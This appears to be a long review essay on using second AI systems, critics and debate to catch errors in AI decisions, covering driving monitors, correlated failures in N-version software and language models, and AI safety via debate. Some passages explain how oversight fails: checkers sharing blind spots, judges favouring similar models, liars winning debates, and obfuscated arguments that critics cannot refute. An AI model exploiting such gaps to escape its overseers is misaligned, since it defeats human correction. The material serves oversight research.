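The usual measures of driving error have the same weakness. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines methods for predicting when a driving system will fail. A common definition of failure is a planned path that averages more than two metres from the path an expert drove. Two cars that follow the same line at different speeds can be that far apart, so the measure does not distinguish bad steering from harmless differences in timing.

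### Searching recorded driving for rare cases

Most of these objections matter less when the method is used for its original purpose, finding rare cases for retraining. Under the same assumptions as before, the arbitrator would select about 49 of the 420 hours, and those would include 90% of all the time in disengagement periods, so an engineer could skip almost nine-tenths of the video and lose little. Cases where the two systems make different but safe steering choices are also not much of a problem, since a fork in the road may be worth adding to the training data even if neither system was wrong.

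Engineers don't need a second system to find disengagements, however, because the car already logs them. Disagreement between the systems can also reveal difficult scenes in which the driver never took over. The experiment counts these scenes as false alarms, so the 90.4% gives almost no indication of how many useful ones the method finds. Fridman and colleagues say their central idea is that training on such cases can make a driving system more robust, but they don't report retraining a system on them.

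Wang and Zhou give a small example of how comparing video with a car's recorded signals can reveal faults. They used simple limits on measurements such as braking force and distance from the lane centre to select potentially dangerous takeovers, and people then reviewed 749 of them. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals. Which component was at fault can't be determined from the recordings, but the 97 clips would give a developer specific cases to investigate.

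Disagreement can also point to a fault in the testing equipment. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran lane-keeping systems on the same virtual roads in different driving simulators. On one 70-metre road, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. On average, only 47% of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in another. Searching in two at once raised this to 70%. They therefore prioritize failures on which simulators agree, whereas arguing machines prioritizes disagreements. An engineer looking for rare cases in simulated driving would need to check that the simulator didn't cause the failure before attributing it to the car.

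### Predicting failure directly

A monitor can also learn to recognise difficult scenes without steering. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, built an early example around the time of the Autopilot experiment. They divided about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal sets. They trained a network on the first set to predict a human driver's steering and speed. They then ran it on the second set, noted where its predictions differed from the human's driving by more than a fixed amount, and trained another network to predict those differences up to two seconds ahead, keeping the third set for testing. The second network needed a separate training set because the first would make unrealistically few mistakes on data it had learned from.

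Hecker and colleagues then used the predictor to decide when to hand the car to a human, and compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of driving time. With a human driving 25% of the time, their measure of safety improved by 19% under the strictest definition of failure (5 degrees or 2 km/h from the human) and by 154% under the loosest (10 degrees or 5 km/h). The predictor also did better than a method based on the driving network's own uncertainty.

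This approach learns which scenes cause trouble for a particular driving system, whereas arguing machines infers trouble from disagreement between two systems. Learning this requires records of what the driving system would have done while a human was driving. An outsider cannot easily get these from a product like Autopilot, whose steering is visible only when it is switched on. Hecker and colleagues also define "failure" as a disagreement, in their case between a network and a human driver. Their network often "failed" at intersections, partly because it wasn't given the direction the driver meant to go.

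Some newer monitors try to predict crashes or other serious failures instead. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes monitors that learn to recognize which of a driving system's planned paths are likely to end in a collision. In simulation, their warnings trigger the brakes, so the test covers both whether the warnings are right and what happens after them. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the driving system's internal representation of the car, the road and nearby traffic, so a manufacturer could use this method but someone checking a black box from outside could not. On the simulated driving benchmark Bench2Drive, it gave better and earlier warnings than the other monitors tested.

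Simple signals are hard to beat, though. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* rates monitors with the same ranking score that Gorbett and Jana used, on which guessing gets 0.5. When failure was defined as heading in a different direction from the expert, a monitor that used only the driving command, such as an instruction to turn, scored 0.795. Heading differences are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a command to turn is already a good predictor of failure.

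Wang and Zhou's analysis of braking is the closest recent work to a direct test of disagreement. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over behind another vehicle. They applied it to the period before takeovers, simulating one second of human driving from the car's actual position and speed. They compared the two using looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap between the vehicles. If the real car shows more looming than the simulated human would have allowed, the two disagree about how hard to brake. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher.

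So disagreement with the simulated driver did give warning. But a monitor that already used the car's speed, its closing speed and its current looming scored 0.756 on the same kind of ranking test, and adding the disagreement raised the score only to 0.765. The Autopilot experiment did not include such a comparison. An alarm triggered by sharp bends or faded lane markings would need no second steering system, and Fridman and colleagues' results don't show how close it would come to 90.4%.

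## Independence: why separately built systems fail together

Premise 2 of the argument holds that when the primary system errs, the secondary usually gives a different answer. It rests on the hope that systems built separately make unrelated mistakes. Two systems' errors are independent if learning that one has erred on a case doesn't change the chance that the other has erred on it. The chance that both err is then the product of their error rates, so two systems that are each wrong once in 1,000 cases would both be wrong once in a million.

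Training two systems separately doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, even if the developers shared no code and neither system received the other's output. Only a comparison of the errors can establish independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain in *Modelling software design diversity* that writers on the subject use the word "independent" freely for both the way systems are built and the way their errors are related. The definition concerns errors rather than answers, since two accurate systems agree most of the time simply because both are right.

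### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Software engineers tried to exploit independence long before anyone paired neural networks. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output. With only two versions, a vote can't settle a disagreement, so the system needs a safe fallback. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Arguing machines are very similar, except that they refer disagreements to a human supervisor.

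The railway example comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

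Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

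The students had made the same mistakes without any contact. For one condition, a program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. It could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees when they do, but more than one programmer remembered only one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

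Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, which used students, short programs and a single problem. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed the experiment. On experience, they had already pointed out that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. They also never claimed that redundancy was useless. As Littlewood and colleagues note, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment did rule out calculating how often programs fail together by multiplying their individual failure rates.

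### Why hard cases break independence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why this should happen even when developers work completely separately. Of all the versions of a program that developers might write from a given specification, θ(x) is the share that fail on input x, so it measures how difficult x is.

1. Pick two versions at random, without letting one choice affect the other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
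2. In use, the input is random too. The average error rate of a single version is E[θ], the mean of θ over all inputs. Independence would therefore predict that both versions fail with probability (E[θ])².
3. The actual probability is the mean of the squares, and the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, two separately written versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

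Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all versions fail on each of these, and that no version fails on anything else. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% of inputs, or one in 40,000. But both fail on a hard input a quarter of the time, so they actually fail together on 1% × 25% of inputs, or one in 400, which is 100 times as often.

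In this example, neither version influences the other, but one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Seeing the first version fail therefore raises the estimated chance that the second will fail from 0.5% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to two separately trained neural networks that both have to read a road sign through fog.

A second version still helps here, because it is right on half of the inputs where the first one fails. If the two failed independently, it would be right on 99.5% of them. Making each version more reliable doesn't close this gap. If the developers halve the number of hard inputs, each version's error rate falls to 0.25%, but the second version still fails on half of the inputs where the first one fails. The two then fail together 200 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

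The model has two practical limits. It gives an average over all the pairs that developers could have produced, but an operator has one particular pair, which may be better or worse than average. Estimating θ for a new task would also take a great many separately developed versions, which nobody has outside an experiment. Littlewood and colleagues write that the level of dependence has to be measured rather than assumed.

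### Methods that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same development process. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller allowed the teams to work in deliberately different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both versions fail becomes

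E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, if the hard 1% of inputs is different for each method, versions made by the two methods never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

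Two systems can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but there is little sign of this in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs with artificially seeded errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They conclude, more modestly, that if two methods are equally reliable, using both is likely to be better than using one of them twice.

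An operator who chooses a checker only for how different it is can end up with a bad one if the candidates are not equally reliable. In the example, two versions from method A fail together on 0.25% of inputs. If a checker that fails at random on 60% of all inputs replaces one of them, its errors are independent of the remaining version's. But the remaining version fails on 0.5% of inputs, so the two fail together on 0.5% × 60% = 0.3%, slightly more than before.

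### Error correlation in the original pairs

The same formula works for two particular systems if θ is set to 1 on cases that a system gets wrong and 0 on the rest. For the ImageNet pair in *Arguing Machines*, the counts reconstructed earlier show that both networks were wrong on 20.2% of images, compared with 7.3% if their errors had been independent. Dividing the excess by its natural scale, which depends on the two error rates, gives the error correlation:

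(0.202 − 0.073) / √(0.252 × 0.748 × 0.290 × 0.710) ≈ 0.66

A value of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and 1 means both systems fail on exactly the same cases. At 0.66, VGG is wrong on 80% of the images that ResNet gets wrong, but on only 12% of those that ResNet gets right. ImageNet's wrong labels probably account for part of the overlap.

The networks gave the same wrong label on 53% of the images that both got wrong. Two networks picking at random from the 999 wrong labels would have matched about 0.1% of the time. The rate of undetected shared errors is how often both systems err multiplied by how often they then choose the same wrong answer. For this pair, 20.2% × 53% gives 10.7%. Separate development might reduce either quantity, so a study that measures only one of them is incomplete.

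Nobody can make this calculation for the driving pair, because there is no record of the correct steering to compare against. But there is good reason to expect shared errors, since the network learned from Autopilot's steering. If Autopilot regularly follows an old lane line through roadworks, the network learns from those frames to do the same. A network that imitated Autopilot perfectly would never disagree with it, so the disagreements come from places where the imitation failed. Some of those failures are useful, and some are just poor steering.

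The network's imitation of Autopilot was far from perfect, and it trained on so few frames that Autopilot's rarest mistakes can have had little effect on it. It also had its own camera, but both cameras faced forward, so low sun that dazzles one is likely to dazzle the other. Training the network on human steering, as Hecker and colleagues did for their failure predictor, would stop it from imitating Autopilot, but the two systems would still share a view of the road.

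### Language models that make the same mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, systems that write and test software with little supervision. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each to write one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

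Geometry was again the main problem. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

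Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It was best at removing extreme results. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Only about a third of the groups failed at all, and those failed about 415 times on average. Almost all the remaining failures belonged to one block that the group members shared, so voting among them could not remove it.

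Multiple-choice questions make it possible to measure this across many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues took pairs of models and counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This is the second of the two quantities that determine the rate of undetected shared errors. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

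More accurate models shared more wrong answers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were closer, at about 5 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company. Some of the accuracy effect may come from faulty answer keys, since questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Faulty keys would matter less in a hospital than on a leaderboard, but they can't explain why weaker models also give the same wrong answers so often.

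Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity differently. They start from an older measure, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and corrects for chance. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will match in this sense on 82% of questions. But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Their own measure, called CAPA, counts them as a disagreement, and it also uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Both measures have the form

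(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no more agreement than independent models of the same accuracy would show, and 1 means complete agreement. The ImageNet networks illustrate the difference. If the thousand labels are treated as the options of a multiple-choice question and only top choices count, the pair scores about 0.65 on error consistency and 0.50 on CAPA. The lower figure is the better guide for arguing machines, which can detect a shared failure as long as the answers differ.

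Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, so stronger models make more similar mistakes. They also had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Kim and colleagues report that a model that marked others against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the errors they shared with it.

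The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already settled. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 without the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. Spiro compares these averages with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to a single forecaster with noise.

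That conclusion is too strong, because this kind of correlation is high even for well-calibrated forecasters. Suppose two forecasters each say 70% on every question, and 70% of the answers are yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but both are 0.3 too low on every yes and 0.7 too high on every no, so their errors correlate perfectly. Spiro also took the human range from earlier research instead of calculating it on the same questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

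Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. The models erred on the same questions and in the same direction. On one set of questions, averaging the answers of 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if the biases had been independent. The answer key contained some suspect answers, but too few to be the main cause of the shared errors.

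Researchers sometimes express correlation as an effective number of independent systems. If every pair among *n* systems has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is equivalent to averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent systems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that adding AI judges can raise this number only up to a limit. The formula puts the limit at 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are equivalent to only about two independent ones. The measure is easy to misuse. For example, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) equates five models to about 1.6 independent evaluations, but it correlates their answers instead of their errors. By that method, five models that never made a mistake would always agree and count as one.

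Correlated errors also hurt voting more than they hurt a check that calls a human. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. On many questions, a correct minority lost the vote. An arbitrator that called a human whenever any model dissented would have caught all of these cases, but it would have made a great many calls.

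### What makes systems fail differently

Choosing a checker from another company is the easiest step, but it guarantees little independence. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that different brands may have common origins because companies train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Among the small models in the estimation study, those from the same family were not detectably more correlated than the rest.

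Using a second model from a different family does seem to help when that model reads the first one's answer and decides whether to accept it. The largest comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, from school mathematics to Sudoku. Its main measure is verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and the answers its checker accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points.

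Checking helped least when a model checked its own work, somewhat more when it checked a model from the same family, and most when it checked one from a different family. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. They also found much larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, which makes sense because a checker can retrace a calculation but has no steps to retrace when it has learned the same false fact.

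Song's experiment with reviewers of code and documents is a smaller test of the same idea. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 30 items, a mix of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each was given five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85 (56.7%). The two different models still missed 65 of the same errors. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have both missed about 54, so the models' misses had a correlation of roughly 0.3.

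It isn't clear that the improvement came from using a different model. GPT-5.4's single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing itself. Repeated runs also varied widely, and the pair behind the main result was among the better ones. A program matched the reviewers' complaints to the planted errors, mostly by line number and keyword, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that two models miss partly different errors, but weak evidence that adding a different model works better than adding an equally good copy of the first.

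Hiding information from the checker might also keep its errors separate from the primary system's. The original secondary system never received the primary's output, so that output could not sway it. A critic loses some of this protection because it has to read the answer it criticises. In one of Song's earlier pilots, reviewers that could see previous reviewers' conclusions confirmed them. But in the larger experiment, hiding the conversation that had produced the work made no significant difference to how well the same model reviewed it. Hiding the original request seemed to help the two weaker outside models slightly and the strongest not at all. Every reviewer saw the work itself, so the experiment did not test a checker that solves the problem from scratch.

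Giving the systems different inputs addresses shared failures closer to their source. Engineers often give an aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, so that one physical cause is less likely to disable them all. In driving, low sun would not dazzle a checker that used radar. Even a small change of input can be enough. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test that reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered inputs after they had failed. Depending on the fault, the second run failed anywhere from never to 99% of the time. But they warn that different sensors protect mainly against physical failures, because the software that interprets the readings can still be built on the same misunderstanding.

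Even with these steps, operators still need to run both systems on cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that operators should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, since an update can unintentionally make the two systems more alike.

Testing alone is not a practical way to verify the strictest reliability standards. Civil aviation rules are usually taken to allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets that standard would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. If two systems failed independently, engineers could test each to a far lower standard and multiply their failure rates, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no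 experiment can justify this multiplication at such low rates. Confirming that two systems fail together only once in a billion hours would itself require observing both for billions of hours.

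## From disagreement to opposing arguments: what the adversarial version assumes

An operator who can't show that two systems fail independently could instead instruct the second system to object every time. The supervisor would then see every case, and no shared error could pass without an objection. But if the second system always objects, the fact that it objected no longer warns of a likely error, so the objection's value lies entirely in its content.

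An independent second opinion comes from a system that does the task itself without reading the primary system's answer, as in the original arguing machines. A free critic reads the primary system's answer and gives reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. An assigned opponent also reads the answer but is instructed to argue against it whatever the evidence.

### One patient, three formats

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe pain in her chest and upper back. The primary system reads her record and outputs "heart attack, start blood thinners". But she actually has a tear in her aorta, the main artery from the heart, and blood thinners could kill her.

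In the second-opinion version, the secondary system reads the same record and outputs "aortic tear". The arbitrator calls the doctor, who learns that the case is doubtful but not why. If the secondary system had also output "heart attack", the arbitrator would not have called the doctor.

A free critic disagrees with the diagnosis and cites a nurse's note recording blood pressure 40 points lower in the left arm than in the right. A torn aorta would explain that difference, but a heart attack usually wouldn't. The doctor gets the same warning, plus evidence that can be checked in a minute by measuring both arms again.

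An assigned opponent might make the same case, but the two behave differently when the next patient has an ordinary heart attack. The critic agrees with the diagnosis, and treatment goes ahead. The opponent argues for a torn aorta again, correctly pointing out that the pain reached the back and that nobody has measured the pressure in both arms. The doctor has to work out from the argument alone that this objection is weak, and the patient loses heart muscle during the delay.

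Suppose the primary misdiagnoses 5 of every 100 such patients, and the critic disagrees with 4 of those 5 diagnoses and with 10 of the 95 correct ones.

| Format | Cases the doctor reviews | Primary wrong in those cases | Errors that no one reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free critic | 14 | 4 (29%) | 1 |
| Assigned opponent | 100 | 5 (5%) | 0 |

The chance that the diagnosis is wrong rises from 5% to 29% when the critic disagrees and falls to about 1% when it agrees. It stays at 5% when the assigned opponent disagrees. By the earlier arithmetic, a check helps only if the supervisor, here the doctor, errs less often than the primary on the reviewed cases. The doctor must therefore get more than 95% of those cases right with the opponent, but only 71% with the critic.

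The assigned opponent has one advantage, which shows in the last column, where the critic agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An opponent told to argue against that diagnosis might have found the nurse's note. A hospital could combine the formats by using a critic or a second opinion to identify disputed cases, and bringing in an advocate for each side only in those.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a free critic, which chooses "agree" or "disagree" before anyone argues, to avoid what they call forced false advocacy, in which a system has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The same problem affects consultancy, the usual comparison procedure, in which one system argues for one answer unopposed. Requiring a consultant to defend a wrong answer makes consultancy look worse than it would be in use, and debate look better by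 comparison.

### Debate as a game

Most of the theory of opposing arguments starts from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their game has these rules:

1. Two players receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One player's win is the other's loss.

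The last rule exists because the method assumes the two sides don't coordinate. If both sides could benefit from fooling the judge, they would have no reason to expose each other.

The players choose their own answers, so neither is assigned to oppose the other. Irving and colleagues also meant the game to train AI systems, not to check single decisions. A system that had learned to win debates honestly would normally give its answer without a debate.

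In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A debate follows a single line through all the possible arguments instead of listing the merits of both places. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the other lines. Similarly, an amateur can judge which of two Go masters is better by counting the score at the end of a game, even without being able to evaluate the moves.

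The idea is appealing because it could let a weak judge check claims far too large to verify directly. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below a million. She also states how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

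Irving and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. With perfect players, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result only an analogy, because real AI systems are not perfect players and real judges are people.

### The digit experiment

In 2018 language models couldn't sustain a debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Each player named a digit, and one always had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge, a small neural network trained on random pixels,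 then picked whichever of the two digits fit better.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change digit | Honest player wins, liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment made a large difference. A liar who has named a 3 has to make every pixel fit a 3, while one who hasn't can switch to whatever digit the revealed pixels resemble. An assigned opponent in a hospital should also have to name its alternative diagnosis at the start.

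The columns are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone and between two in the committed debate. That made its task easier in the debate, but the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any succeeded. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so they came much closer to perfect play than debaters arguing in words would.

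Neither player could reveal a false pixel, which is probably the most important limit on the result. Most of the lies that succeeded involved one shape contained in another, such as a 5 passed off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players may reveal only ink, so an honest player can't refute the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. The equivalent in a hospital would be a critic that can quote the record but can't point out that a test is missing.

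### A false claim is harder to defend than a true one

The game depends on this assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an informal trial with people, the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In an example debate, the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there should also be green just above or below it. The liar has to support each lie with another, while the honest player has to refute only one of them.

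A true claim doesn't always have that advantage. Many diagnoses rest on a dozen weak signs, none convincing on its own. An opponent who may attack any single point can make such a case look weaker than a false diagnosis supported by one vivid sign. Irving and colleagues suggest that the players state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak sign only if its advocate has overstated it. They add that people often judge such arguments badly and that only experiments can show whether this works.

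The little evidence on the arguments themselves is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already held. A judge could therefore learn something even from an opponent assigned to disagree, since its case should be less convincing when it argues against its own view. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments against the models' own views were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance, so a judge can't rely on how polished an objection is to tell whether it is sound.

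### The critic can find the flaw

Irving and colleagues want players of about equal strength, since a much stronger one could make false claims that the other can't refute. The simplest way to get this is to have a model debate a copy of itself. But a copy is an awkward check on life-critical decisions because it has the same blind spots as the primary. A model from another family will have partly different blind spots, but it may be too weak to follow what the primary did.

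Elasky and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks its claims instead of trusting them. An operator can test whether a particular critic and judge meet these conditions by using past cases with known answers.

Past cases may make the critic look more reliable than it is, though. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A critic trained on the same reviewers' approval might well miss them too. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, giving each player access to the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily to refute. But when a company keeps the workings of its black-box product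 secret, nobody outside the company can do this.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A critic can also have proof that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain such obfuscated arguments. Let *x* be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time.

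Alice falsely claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor of *x*. Bob can run the quick test, so he knows that at least one statement is false, but he has to guess which. If only one is false in each round, he has a one in ten chance of picking it, and a one in 100,000 chance of picking correctly in five rounds in a row. Otherwise the debate ends on a true statement and Alice wins. She can do this even though she doesn't know where the factor is either. A treatment plan based on a simulation with millions of steps could hide an error in the same way.

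The problem arose on its own in earlier debate experiments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that debaters may drift towards such arguments. The original theorem doesn't rule this out for real debaters, because it assumes perfect players who can factor any number.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave the first reply, a protocol in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation (polynomial in the size of the question) to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge rules on only a few steps, but the debaters must write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person can judge. Alice's false proof then fails, because listing every range down to single numbers would take longer than the age of the universe. If the number were prime, an honest Alice would write out the quick test instead.

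This theorem assumes that a complete argument of manageable length exists and that the honest side can produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the programmer of a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Few medical judgments come with such a detailed argument.

In their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

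1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, until a human judges the last one.
5. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she has correctly identified in Bob's probabilities.

Bob answers the false proof by giving each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can't tell which range has one, so whichever she picks, Bob is probably off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round he is off by about one point, so Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

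The price is that Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a true argument. Alice can overcome this only if her argument doesn't collapse when a few subclaims fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

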